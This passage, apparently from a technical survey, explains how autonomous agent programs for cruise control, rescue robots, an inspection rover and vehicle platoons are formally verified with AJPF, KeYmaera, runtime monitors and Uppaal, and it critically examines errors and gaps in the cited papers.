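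The two assumptions cut the number of states by about two-thirds and the checking time by nearly three-quarters. However, the printed formula for generating the combinations uses "if and only if" where the assumptions require only "if one, then not the other". Read literally, it allows only four combinations, all with the driver pressing exactly one pedal. That would exclude normal cruise control use, when the driver presses neither pedal. This is probably a slip in the paper, but if the tool used the formula as printed, the structured check covered much less than it seemed to.

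Verification can miss a crash even when its assumptions about the environment are sensible. Ferrando and colleagues changed the agent so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated into an unsafe gap. AJPF rejected the new program in the unstructured environment, because a driver could keep accelerating and the car would never brake. The program passed in the structured environment, which assumes that drivers never do this, but the researchers could make the car crash when they ran the program in a motorway simulator.

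### Monitoring the assumptions

Their remedy was to check the assumptions while the system runs. They write the environment model once, as a *trace expression*, which describes the permitted sequences of events. An event is the addition or removal of a shared belief, or an action by the agent. One tool turns the expression into a Java environment for AJPF. Another uses the same expression as a *runtime monitor*, a program that follows the events in the running system and reports any that the expression doesn't permit.

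The assumption about accelerating only when it is safe works like this:

| Current situation | Event that violates the assumption |
|---|---|
| Gap unsafe, accelerator up | The driver presses the accelerator |
| Gap safe, accelerator up | None |
| Gap safe, accelerator down | The gap stops being safe |

In the simulator, the monitor reported an error when the driver accelerated into the unsafe gap. The error showed that the car had left the conditions under which the proof held, though it did not prevent the crash. If the monitor reports an error during testing, the engineers can correct the model and run AJPF again. If it reports one in service, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a fail-safe system, or having the system reason about whether it is still safe.

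The last row of the table suggests that this assumption would soon be violated in traffic. If another car cuts in while the driver is pressing the accelerator, the gap stops being safe and the monitor reports a violation, although the driver has done nothing wrong. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a violation does not always mean danger, and they leave distinguishing harmless violations from serious ones to later work.

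The monitor checks only whether the agent's inputs stay within the range that AJPF explored. The agent's proof depends on this condition. However, the monitor reads the shared beliefs, so it cannot detect when they are false. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting a safe gap, the monitor detects no violation, so the sensors need separate evidence. The method also relies on the generated Java environment matching the trace expression, which the researchers had not proved.

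Trace expressions are hard to read and write, so in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) added a simpler language that a compiler translates into trace expressions. They applied the method to the cruise-control agent and a simulation of the Curiosity Mars rover. Dennis's 2024 manual directs users to this work if they build assumptions into their environments.

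Monitors can also help with the parts of a system that AJPF leaves out. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes how researchers checked a simulated rover with three tools. They used AJPF for the agent, the program verifier Dafny for the agent's interface with the environment, and the model checker FDR4 for the software that carries out the agent's actions. They then used all three models to guide the construction of runtime monitors.

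### Actions that stop working properly

Machines wear out, so an action that worked at launch may fail years later. A proof made with purely random percepts can still hold, because it doesn't depend on actions working. For example, an agent driving a car with worn brakes still accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. A result that depends on an assumption such as "movement succeeds" may no longer apply, because a worn thruster can make the assumption false.

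*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for a Gwendolen agent to notice such changes and adapt. The agent would keep a *self-model* listing each action's required conditions and expected results. Each action would start as "functional", become "suspect" if it began to fail, and become "deprecated" after repeated failures. An automated planner would then look for other actions with the same results and use them to repair the agent's plans. If it found none, the agent could try to learn a new description of what the failing action now does.

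One example is a Mars rover that has to collect a rock at one waypoint and analyse it at another. If a drive takes too much time or energy, the rover treats it as a failure. It can try again if the failure looks isolated. Otherwise, it searches for another route. If the rover can still reach the waypoint but needs longer than before, it can update the expected time in its self-model.

This was a research plan that Stringer and colleagues had not yet implemented. Their outline of the monitoring procedure would need some work. It marks an action as failed as soon as the observed results differ from the expected ones, even if the action is still in progress. Read literally, this rule would mark every drive as failed before the rover arrived. The procedure also starts repairing plans after the first mismatch, with no "suspect" stage.

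Repairing a plan also changes the agent program, so the old proof no longer covers it. Stringer and colleagues propose running AJPF again on the repaired program, and they hope to identify cases in which this is unnecessary. Otherwise, the rover might have to wait a long time before using its new plan, because even the small satellite programs took up to 79 minutes to check on a laptop. For systems such as drones, where learning from failure is dangerous, the researchers recommend a controlled stop rather than trying to recover.

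## Combining the agent proof with a proof about the controller

Several of the satellite results hold only if "movement succeeds", meaning a satellite that follows a path eventually believes it has arrived. AJPF cannot prove this assumption, because it depends on thrusters and equations of motion that are not in the agent program. Engineers have to show it separately, by a proof about the controller or by tests, and then combine that result with the agent proof.

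The usual way to combine the two proofs is *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each proof shows that a component ensures some guarantee if some assumption holds. When one component's guarantee implies another's assumption, the two statements can be chained. Suppose AJPF proves "if movement succeeds, the satellite eventually believes it is in position", and a control engineer proves "if the fuel lines are intact, movement succeeds". Together these give "if the fuel lines are intact, the satellite eventually believes it is in position". The combined result still assumes that the fuel lines are intact, which a technician can check.

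The chain of guarantees must not be circular. For example, if two robots at a doorway each guarantee to go through once the other has, both can keep that guarantee by standing still forever.

### Finding the human on a grid

Dennis and colleagues worked through a small example with their search robot, on a grid of nine squares from (0, 0) to (2, 2). They used AJPF to check that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square:

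```
[]~B(s, human) -> ( <>B(s, at(0,0)) & <>B(s, at(0,1)) & ... & <>B(s, at(2,2)) )
```

Here `s` is the search robot, and `human` means that a human is in its current square. "Always" covers only the if-part. The paper also prints an expanded version with "always" around the whole formula, which is much stronger. It would require the robot to go on to visit all nine squares whenever it sees nobody. A robot that found someone in its second square and stopped would violate it, because it saw nobody in the first. The input the researchers gave their theorem prover has "always" on the if-part only, so the expansion is probably a misprint.

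The formula concerns only beliefs. To conclude that the robot really finds the human, they added three assumptions about the world:

- **Correct sensors:** the robot believes it sees a human whenever the human is in its square, and at no other time.
- **Correct movement:** at every moment, the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is in that square.
- **Stationary human:** the human stays in one square throughout.

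The conclusion is that at some moment the robot is in the human's square and believes it sees the human. Call that square h. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot never believes it sees a human.
2. By the agent proof, it eventually believes it is in h.
3. By correct movement, it is then really in h.
4. The human is there too, because the human has not moved.
5. By correct sensors, the robot believes it sees a human, which contradicts step 1.
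6. So the robot does believe it sees a human at some moment. By correct sensors, it is in the human's square at that moment.

Dennis and colleagues also used a prover called the Logics Workbench to do this automatically. They replaced each belief and each fact with a plain label, such as `ba00` for "the robot believes it is at (0, 0)" and `ar00` for "the robot is at (0, 0)". The prover needs no theory of belief because only the assumptions connect the two labels.

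Each part of the argument is necessary. In the cases below, the human starts at (2, 2) and everything not mentioned works perfectly.

| What is missing | How the search can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent proof | The robot stays at (0, 0) for ever. |
| Correct sensors: no false alarms | The robot mistakes a warm pipe at (0, 1) for a human and stops searching. |
| Correct sensors: no misses | The robot drives through (2, 2), detects nobody and concludes that the area is empty. |
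| Correct movement | The wheels slip. The robot searches (2, 1) twice and believes that the second time was (2, 2). |
| Stationary human | The human crawls to (0, 0) after the robot has searched it. |

The deduction uses both halves of the sensor assumption but only half of the movement assumption, namely that the robot is in a square whenever it believes it is. The deduction still holds if the robot is sometimes in a square without believing it is there.

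Even that half is false for the published program. Before commanding a move, the program adds the belief that the robot is in the new square, so for at least one reasoning cycle the robot believes it is somewhere it has not yet reached. Read strictly, the assumption fails in every run where the robot moves, and the theorem is vacuously true for those runs. This is easy to fix by removing the old belief before the move and adding the new one after the robot arrives. But neither AJPF nor the Logics Workbench could have revealed the problem, because AJPF did not check the assumption and the prover was not given the program.

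The same method can combine proofs about two agents. AJPF verified that if a search robot believes it has found someone, it eventually believes it has told the lifting robot. It also verified that if the lifting robot receives such a message, it eventually believes the human is free. If every message arrives, these results imply that whenever the search robot believes it has found someone, the lifting robot eventually believes the human is free. Checking the robots separately also keeps the searches small, because AJPF doesn't have to explore every combination of their states.

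In a more realistic version, the lifting robot keeps removing rubble until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. Because the sensors might never indicate this, AJPF could prove only that the robot eventually intends to free the human or believes the human is free. Proving that the robot succeeds then requires also assuming that a robot with this intention eventually believes the rubble is clear.

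### A model of two cars

Nobody proved the assumptions in the rescue example. For the cruise-control agent, a proof about the physical side already existed. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, modelled a leading car and a follower on a straight lane, using these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_f, v_f | position and speed of the follower |
| x_l, v_l | position and speed of the leader |
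| A | greatest possible acceleration |
| b, B | weakest and strongest emergency braking that a car might have |
| ε | longest time that a car can take to react |

The model is a loop. Each car chooses an acceleration, both cars move for at most ε seconds according to the ordinary equations of motion, and then they choose again. The leader may do anything from braking at B to accelerating at A. The follower has three options:

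- It may always brake, at a rate between b and B.
- It may choose any acceleration from −B to A if the gap satisfies a condition called Safe.
- It may stay still if it has stopped.

This describes a range of permitted choices rather than a particular cruise control. The proof covers any real system that always stays within the range, whatever its reasons for choosing a given acceleration. An agent can therefore aim for the speed limit or follow the highway code without anyone having to redo the proof about the physics.

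### Deriving the safe distance

The condition Safe comes from the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as possible while the follower accelerates as hard as possible for the full reaction time and then brakes as weakly as the model allows.

The leader stops after travelling v_l²/2B. During the reaction time, the follower travels εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε. Braking from that speed takes a further (v_f + Aε)²/2b. The follower must stop behind the leader, so:

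x_f + εv_f + Aε²/2 + (v_f + Aε)²/2b < x_l + v_l²/2B

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the published condition:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

The 2013 paper by Dennis and colleagues reproduces this condition, but its preprint omits εv_f, the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. At motorway speeds, this is by far the largest part of the reaction distance. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second.

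| Part of the gap | Original condition | As printed in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in braking distance | 90 − 56.25 = 33.75 m | 33.75 m |
| Allowance for reaction time | 1.4 × (0.25 + 15) = 21.35 m | 1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35 m |
| Gap needed | 55.1 m | 34.1 m |

A gap of 40 metres would satisfy the printed condition. If the leader then braked fully and the follower accelerated for half a second before braking at 5 metres per second squared, the follower would hit the stationary leader at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h.

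The omission is probably a typing error, and the researchers' simulator may well have used the right formula. It doesn't affect the agent proof either way. During checking, the verification environment supplies or withholds the percept "safe" at random, so AJPF never calculates a distance. The agent accelerates only when it believes "safe", whether that stands for 55 metres, 34 metres or no distance at all. The whole argument therefore depends on the software calculating "safe" correctly, which Dennis and colleagues assumed.

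### How the hybrid proof works

Loos, Platzer and Nistor did not have to follow the cars through every possible journey. They found an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. It is that the follower is behind the leader and would stop behind it if both braked now, the follower at b and the leader at B:

x_f < x_l and x_f + v_f²/2b < x_l + v_l²/2B

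The invariant is weaker than Safe because it has no allowance for reaction time, and the controller relies on this difference. When Safe holds, the follower can take any action for ε seconds and the invariant will still be true afterwards. When Safe fails, the invariant still holds from the previous pass, so the follower has just enough room to brake.

The proof divides into cases according to whether each car is braking, holding its speed or accelerating. In the hardest case, the leader brakes at B and the follower accelerates at A. For this case, Loos and colleagues supplied an intermediate formula, the safe-distance condition with the full reaction time replaced by the time elapsed so far. KeYmaera could then complete the case with little further help. The other cases with a braking leader and an accelerating follower are easier because gentler braking or acceleration leaves more room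 between the cars.

The proof extends the two-car result to a whole lane by showing that if each car is safely behind the next, it is also safely behind every car further ahead. The model represents a lane change as a car disappearing from one lane and appearing in another, and permits this only where there is a safe gap in front and behind. Only the two-car part of the proof depends on the details of the controller, so a manufacturer with a different controller would have to redo only that part.

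The model still assumes that lanes are straight, that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly, and that cars have no length, although adding the length to the follower's position would correct the last of these. It also assumes that every car receives accurate information about the car ahead within ε seconds. Loos and colleagues left inaccurate sensors and curved lanes to future work.

### Does the agent stay within the model?

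The combined argument for the cruise-control car would go like this:

1. The agent commands acceleration only when it believes "safe" (proved in AJPF).
2. It believes "safe" only when the safe-distance condition holds (assumed).
3. The car never accelerates harder than A, and when the agent commands braking, it brakes at b or more (assumed).
4. A car that brakes at b or more whenever the condition fails never hits the car in front, provided that it starts at a safe distance (proved in KeYmaera).

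The hybrid proof requires the follower to brake when the condition fails, but the agent proof shows only that it doesn't accelerate. An agent that coasted whenever it lost the belief "safe" would pass the check in AJPF but could still hit a lorry in front of it.

The actual cruise-control program does brake when it loses the belief, but it leaves the permitted range in at least two situations. One is the start-up case described earlier, in which it never commands the brakes. The other occurs when the driver is already braking, because the abstraction engine then applies the amount of braking set by the pedal. A driver who touches the pedal lightly might slow the car at 1 metre per second squared, when the model in the example above requires at least 5.

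Dennis and colleagues showed that adding goals and traffic rules did not stop the agent from obeying the constraint on acceleration. This was their aim, which was narrower than proving the whole car safe. To use the hybrid proof in full, an engineer would also have to check that the agent commands braking whenever "safe" is missing, and change the abstraction engine so that a gentle driver cannot weaken that braking.

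### The missing clock

Another mismatch is that the hybrid proof depends on a number of seconds, ε, while AJPF tracks only the order of events. In the trace of the plain Gwendolen program, the agent commanded the brakes three reasoning cycles after its sensors stopped reporting a safe gap. AJPF's result would be the same whether a cycle took a millisecond or a minute. Dennis and colleagues treated reasoning as instantaneous to limit the search.

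In a real car, ε has to cover the whole delay between one sensor reading and the moment when the response to the next reading takes effect. That includes the interval between readings, the abstraction engine's work, the agent's reasoning cycles and the time that the brakes take to respond. With the same speeds and braking rates as before, the gap needed grows quickly:

| Reaction time | Gap needed |
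|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 38.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 55.1 m |
| 1 s | 77.2 m |
| 2 s | 123.4 m |

Suppose the engineers calculate "safe" assuming a reaction time of half a second, but the Java virtual machine occasionally pauses to free memory, so the car takes a full second to react. Both proofs are still correct, but the car may be 22 metres too close. The engineers therefore need evidence about the slowest possible response, either from measurements or from a model with clocks, such as the timed automata in the platooning study.

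A larger value for ε is safer but limits performance. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013) studied this tradeoff in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, for cars that receive updates by radio. A car that allows more time for an update is more likely to get one, but it cannot safely accelerate as hard while it waits.

### Contracts for an inspection robot

The cruise-control argument has two main proofs. A robot built with the Robot Operating System (ROS) may have dozens of separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, a revised version of a 2022 paper, give each important node a *contract*, which consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For two nodes in a row, the rule for combining contracts is:

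```
A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁      A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂      G₁ ⇒ A₂
─────────────────────────────────────
             A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂
```

If the first node's assumption holds, its guarantee eventually holds. That satisfies the second node's assumption, so the second node's guarantee eventually holds too. Similar rules cover a node that feeds several others and a node that needs several inputs. The rule for several inputs assumes that each output remains available until the others arrive. This needs care in practice, because a radiation reading from the previous room could still be available when the robot enters the next one.

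They applied the method to a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled rover, which had to inspect 12 points in a nuclear waste store. A Gwendolen agent chose where to go next. The researchers reduced the ROS system to three nodes, added the agent as a fourth, and checked each in a different way:

| Node | What it guarantees | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It outputs exactly one estimated position. | They reviewed the code. |
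| Navigation | It reports arrival when the estimated position matches the commanded one. | They ran 47 simulated journeys to random places. |
| Radiation sensor | It reports green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250 (the paper gives no units). | They wrote a proof by hand. |
| Agent | It inspects each point, then moves to the next, and returns to the entrance if the radiation is orange or red. | They used AJPF. |

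The navigation result depends heavily on what counts as "arrival". The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average, within the 25 cm tolerance the researchers had set, and they concluded that the node met its contract. But an average is weak support for a guarantee that is supposed to hold every time, and on its worst journey the rover stopped 43 cm away. The reported standard deviation of 4 mm cannot be right, because the best and worst journeys, at 8 and 43 cm, would alone make it at least 3.7 cm.

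Luckcuck and colleagues translated the agent's contract into AJPF's language by hand. "The robot is at point 4" became "the robot believes it was going to point 4 and that its last move succeeded". One translation was too weak. The contract requires the robot to inspect each point it reaches, but the program's `inspect` action doesn't name a point. A robot that skipped point 4 would satisfy "eventually inspects" as soon as it inspected point 5, so they also checked that the robot eventually believes it has inspected each particular point.

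Combining the proofs established that if the robot has a single valid position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantee eventually holds. This was easy to derive because the agent's contract assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green. It doesn't assume that "green" means the room is safe, or that the robot is where navigation reports it to be.

The contracts also don't cover failed navigation, after which the published agent program prints "Failure" and does nothing more. One requirement is that the robot eventually either inspects every point or gives up because of high radiation, but a robot stuck behind a fallen barrel would do neither. AJPF's checks passed because each requirement about moving on or inspecting applied only after a successful move. Another requirement is that the robot should keep inspecting unless the radiation is high, which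 the paper equates with red, but the agent's contract also sends it back at orange. That may be a sensible precaution, but no proof based on the contract can reveal that it conflicts with the requirement.

As a safeguard, the VANDA tool turns the contracts into runtime monitors, which added almost no delay over 30 simulated runs. These monitors check only guarantees. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that checking assumptions too would be wasteful, because one node's assumption is usually another node's guarantee. No node guarantees the assumptions about the physical surroundings, so the monitors don't check them. The trace-expression monitors in the previous section cover some of these assumptions, because they check the inputs assumed in the agent proof.

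Contracts let engineers replace one node without redoing the whole verification. The researchers wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny and verified it against an equivalent contract. But combining contracts proves only what they already imply. For another rover, an earlier team had set out to prove that the battery never runs out, and did so from the contracts of the parts. When Luckcuck and colleagues combined that rover's contracts without choosing a requirement to prove first, they could derive only that the rover recharges fully when it needs to.

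### What each kind of evidence covers

The table below applies to the cruise-control car, assuming that the engineers have both proofs and add tests and runtime monitors.

| Part of the system | Agent proof (AJPF) | Controller proof (KeYmaera) | Tests and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Covers every combination of percepts supplied, but only for the stated requirement. Braking needs its own check. | Permits any choice within the safe range, without examining the agent program. | Tests cover selected situations. |
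| Abstraction | Assumes that "safe" and "brake" have their intended meanings. | Supplies the right formula for "safe", but doesn't check the code that calculates it. | Tests, or a separate proof of the code, must show that it uses the formula correctly. |
| Perception | Covers the agent's response to false percepts, but not whether percepts are true. | Assumes accurate positions and speeds. | Sensor tests estimate how often readings are wrong. Monitors can detect some impossible combinations. |
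| Motion | Leaves it out. | Covers any speeds and distances in an idealised model of straight lanes. | Track tests show how closely a real car follows the model. |
| Timing | Covers the order of events only. | Assumes a reaction within ε seconds. | Measurements estimate the slowest reaction. A proof of the limit needs a model with clocks. |
| Hardware | Assumes that the computer runs the program correctly. | Assumes that the brakes always deliver at least b. | Physical tests and maintenance checks provide the evidence, which can go out of date as parts wear. |

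## Timing and several vehicles: the platooning study

A vehicle platoon is a line of cars or lorries that drive close together to save fuel and road space. A professional driver controls the first vehicle, and the rest follow automatically, exchanging messages. In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) programmed the vehicles' decisions in Gwendolen. They checked a single vehicle's agent program with AJPF and the timing of the whole platoon with another model checker, Uppaal. The distances below come from an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016).

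### Joining and leaving

A vehicle joins in the middle of a platoon as follows:

1. It asks the leader for permission, naming the position it wants.
2. If there is room for another member and nobody else is joining or leaving, the leader tells the vehicle behind that position to drop back.
3. When the gap has reached about 17 metres, the leader sends its agreement.
4. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane.
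5. Automatic speed control takes over and brings the vehicle closer to the one in front.
6. Within 20 metres of that vehicle, automatic steering takes over too, and the newcomer reports to the leader.
7. The leader has the vehicle behind close up to about 5 metres, then confirms that the newcomer has joined.

To leave the platoon, a vehicle requests permission from the leader and waits for it. The vehicle then drops back to the maximum spacing and returns control of speed and steering to its driver, who changes lane. Finally, the vehicle informs the leader that it has left.

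For safety, the leader handles one request at a time. Suppose one vehicle drops back to leave while the vehicle behind it drops back to let a newcomer in. If the first vehicle leaves before the newcomer arrives, the platoon has one very long gap, which it might close just as the newcomer moves in.

Joining has three safety requirements. A vehicle must not change lane before the leader agrees, must not switch on automatic control until it has approached the vehicle in front in the correct lane, and must not switch on automatic steering until it is close enough. The second conflicts with step 5, in which the vehicle approaches under automatic speed control. The third matters mainly at the rear of the platoon, because a car in a 17-metre gap is already within 20 metres of the car in front.

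A vehicle needs the leader's permission to leave the platoon, except in an emergency. While leaving, it must keep automatic control on until it reaches the maximum spacing.

In simplified form, the main plans for joining are:

```
+!joining [achieve] : {~B agreement} <-
      manual_control, ask_leader, *agreement;
+!joining [achieve] : {B agreement, ~B changed_lane} <-
      manual_control, change_lane, *changed_lane;
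+!joining [achieve] : {B agreement, B changed_lane, ~B close_enough} <-
      automatic_speed, *close_enough;
+!joining [achieve] : {B agreement, B changed_lane, B close_enough} <-
      automatic_steering;
```

The last plan reports to the leader and waits for confirmation. Joining is an achieve goal, so the agent selects a plan again after each stage. If the leader withdraws its agreement, the first plan applies again, but only once the agent's current wait has ended.

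### Why AJPF was not enough

AJPF has no clocks, so it cannot prove that joining takes at most 90 seconds. It also could not explore a whole platoon. One vehicle's program has 28 beliefs, 12 goals and 14 actions and messages, and AJPF generated 1,396 states for it. Three such programs would have about 2.7 billion combined states if their states could combine freely. Many of these could never occur, but even a small fraction would be too many for AJPF, which runs a reasoning cycle to reach each state.

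Kamali and colleagues considered using a single logic for time, belief and intention, and a model checker for it. They decided against it partly because certification calls for evidence about the actual agent program, which AJPF could already provide. They had only models of the vehicle controls and communications, not detailed code to check.

### Timed automata

A *timed automaton* is a finite graph with a set of clocks that all advance at the same rate. Its nodes are called locations. An edge can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks, and can reset some clocks to zero. Following an edge takes no time. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must stay true while the automaton is there. Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026) give this definition when they introduce Uppaal in *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*.

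Kamali and colleagues assumed that changing lane takes 20 seconds, give or take 5. One clock, c, is enough to model a successful lane change:

| From | Guard | What happens | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| ready | none | Receives "change lane" and resets c to 0 | changing |
| changing (invariant: c ≤ 25) | c ≥ 15 | Sends "changed lane" | ready |

The guard keeps the automaton in "changing" for at least 15 seconds, and the invariant lets it stay no longer than 25. Several automata can run together and communicate through channels. When one automaton takes a sending edge, another takes a receiving edge at the same moment.

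A clock can have infinitely many values between 15 and 25, so Uppaal represents whole ranges of values with inequalities instead of listing them. It can check that something holds at every moment on every path, or that one event always leads to another. Its requirement language does not allow one temporal operator inside another (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *UPPAAi*), so it is simpler than AJPF's in that respect.

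### Two ways to simplify the platoon

For verification with AJPF, Kamali and colleagues replaced the timed automata for the vehicle and the communications with automata that have no clocks. For example, "receive a reply within 3 seconds" becomes "eventually receive a reply". The untimed automata over-approximate the timed ones because they still allow every run of the timed automata.

For Uppaal, they reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs. They removed all the internal beliefs and intentions from the 1,396 states that AJPF had generated, which left 650 states empty. They deleted these and joined the edges on either side. Merging duplicates left 174 states, and further merging left 34. They then built a Uppaal automaton with 29 locations by hand and added the communication times. Some manual work was necessary because AJPF can record a new belief and an action in a single state, whereas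 Uppaal needs a separate step for each message between automata.

Their theorem combines the two kinds of check. For two vehicles, V₁ and V₂ are the timed vehicle models, A₁ and A₂ are the agent programs, and C is the timed model of communications. A prime marks a simplified version, ∥ means "running together with", and ⊨ means "satisfies".

```
(a)  V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′               ⊨  agent requirements
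(b)  V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′               ⊨  agent requirements
(c)  V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂     ⊨  timing requirements
────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
     V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂       ⊨  both
```

AJPF establishes (a) and (b), and Uppaal establishes (c). The proof has four steps:

1. V₁′ and C′ allow every run of V₁ and C, so the agent requirements in (a) also hold with the timed models.
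2. The same is true of (b).
3. Each agent requirement concerns only one agent, so it still holds when the other vehicle is present.
4. The agent programs contain no timing, so A₁ and A₂ have the same timed behaviour as A₁′ and A₂′. The timing requirements in (c) therefore hold for the real agents too.

### Testing the premises

Removing clocks cannot remove any runs, so the first step is sound for the models V and C. But these models may omit something that a real vehicle does. In the first version of the verification environment, every lane change succeeded. The agent program had no plans for a failed lane change, and AJPF could not detect this because the environment never produced one. The researchers discovered the missing plans when they ran the program in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and corrected both the environment and the program.

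The published agent requirements all concern a single follower, so they fit the premise that agent requirements are local. That premise rules out requirements such as "if a follower believes it has joined, the leader believes so too". The papers also report no AJPF requirement for the leader's program. Uppaal proved that the leader agrees only after the gap has opened, but only for an automaton that represents the leader, so the result might not hold for the program if the two differ.

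The method also does not allow timing and belief operators to be nested inside each other. It can handle "the manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes it has started", but not "within 5 seconds, the agent believes it has started". An engineer might well want a property of the second kind, for example to show that an agent soon realises it has lost contact with the leader. A deadline for a command is easier to handle, because commands are outputs and so remain in the reduced agent.

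Kamali and colleagues justify treating reasoning as instantaneous by saying that agents compute quickly. This is reasonable for joining, where each manoeuvre takes at least 5 seconds. It is harder to accept for emergencies, which they also list among the agent's responsibilities, because a vehicle at 90 km/h covers the normal 5-metre spacing in a fifth of a second. One remedy would be to measure the agent's slowest response and add it to the Uppaal automaton as a delay.

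The weakest premise is that the reduced agent matches the real one. In 2016, Kamali and colleagues built the reduced agent entirely by hand, wrote temporal formulas describing its behaviour, and used AJPF to check that the agent program satisfied them. This showed that the program did nothing the formulas ruled out, but the formulas might not have described the automaton completely. The 2017 algorithm starts from the program itself, but one of its merging rules, as described, compares only the labels of the next states. Two states could look the same one step ahead and differ later, so merging them could remove a run that the real agent can follow. The manual step could introduce further errors, and the researchers left full automation to future work.

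### What AJPF checked

The first joining requirement, in the notation used earlier but with "unless" written out, is:

```
[] (G(f3, joining) -> (~D(f3, change_lane) unless B(f3, agreement)))
```

Here `f3` is the joining vehicle. Kamali and colleagues also give a special case:

```
[] (G(f3, joining) & ~B(f3, agreement)) -> [] ~D(f3, change_lane)
```

This means that a vehicle that keeps trying to join but never receives an agreement never changes lane. It is much weaker than requiring that the vehicle not change lane unless it has already received an agreement, because a vehicle that changed lane a minute *before* receiving one would satisfy it. The paper gives the other safety requirements only in this weaker form, "for the sake of brevity", so it is unclear which form the researchers checked. AJPF could have checked the stronger form, since its "release" operator can express "unless".

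Under the other requirements, a vehicle that never believes it has changed lane must never switch on automatic speed control, and one that never believes it is close enough must never switch on automatic steering. If a request to join eventually brings an agreement, the vehicle must eventually start to change lane.

For the procedure for leaving a platoon, the researchers checked that a vehicle that never receives permission to leave never switches off its automatic speed control. They argue that this also covers the spacing requirement, because the leader gives permission only after the vehicle reports that it has dropped back. But in the procedure they describe, the vehicle drops back after receiving permission. If the program follows that order, a vehicle could hand control to its driver while 5 metres behind the vehicle in front, and the program would still pass the check.

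The 2016 version reports that the agent check took around 12 hours. The 2017 version reports around 20 minutes for a check using an environment that supplies only inputs a vehicle could plausibly produce, though its conclusion still mentions 12 hours. The earlier check also used the same kind of environment, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. Neither version specifies the hardware.

### Checking the whole platoon

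Uppaal checked a leader and three followers in under 3 seconds, also on unspecified hardware. This was fast mainly because the leader deals with one request at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events. The check established that:

- when a vehicle receives an agreement to join, the vehicle behind its new position has already made room;
- a request to join always leads to that vehicle making room;
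- when a vehicle has joined, the vehicle behind it has closed up again;
- a vehicle that joins takes between 50 and 90 seconds;
- a vehicle that leaves takes between 30 and 50 seconds.

The time limits apply only to manoeuvres that succeed. If a driver fails to change lane, the leader waits for the longest permitted time, tells the vehicle behind to close the gap and becomes ready for another request. The requirement about closing up applies only to successful joins, so it doesn't cover this recovery.

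The published manoeuvre times do not add up to the proved limits for joining and leaving a platoon. Joining consists of making room, changing lane, approaching the vehicle in front and closing up. Leaving consists of making room and changing lane. Switching steering between manual and automatic takes no time in the model.

| Step | Published time | Time that would fit the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Making room | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
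| Changing lane | 15–25 s | 15–25 s |
| Approaching | 5–15 s | 5–15 s |
| Closing up | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| **Joining, in total** | **30–70 s** | **50–90 s** |
| **Leaving, in total** | **20–40 s** | **30–50 s** |

The simplest explanation is that the Uppaal model allowed 20 seconds, give or take 5, for a change of spacing, whereas the paper gives 10. The journal version repeats the figures without explaining them. If the published times are right, the upper limits are still true but too generous, and the lower limits are false. A vehicle could then join in 30 seconds. Joining that quickly would not be dangerous in itself, but the checked model would differ from the published one. The times are parameters of the model, so engineers can enter measured values for their own vehicles and run the check again.

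### Lost messages

Neither check covers unreliable communication. Kamali and colleagues explain that a platoon must dissolve if its communications fail, so joining and leaving would stop anyway. But the checked program has no procedure for dissolving the platoon or for keeping it safe during a temporary delay in messages. When the researchers added both, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any requirement.

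This is a serious omission because a platoon depends on its messages. The proofs cover joining and leaving while communication works, but not how the platoon responds when communication fails, which is the failure that would make driving 5 metres apart most dangerous.

The same agent program controlled simulated vehicles in TORCS and small outdoor robots called Jaguar rovers. *Real Hardware Testing of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2017), a post on the project's website, describes a test in which a third rover joined a platoon of two.

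### Adding lanes and space

The original study left the driver to judge whether the next lane was clear. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a spatial controller to decide this, using two kinds of space on the road. A vehicle's *reservation* is the space it needs to operate safely, which is its length plus its braking distance. Its *claim* is the space it plans to move into, and making a claim is like switching on a turn signal.

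To change lanes, the vehicle first claims space in the next lane. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, there is a potential collision, and the controller waits. If the overlap lasts too long, the controller withdraws the claim and reports failure to the agent. Otherwise, it turns the claim into a reservation, so the vehicle temporarily occupies both lanes. The controller gives up the old lane once the vehicle has moved across.

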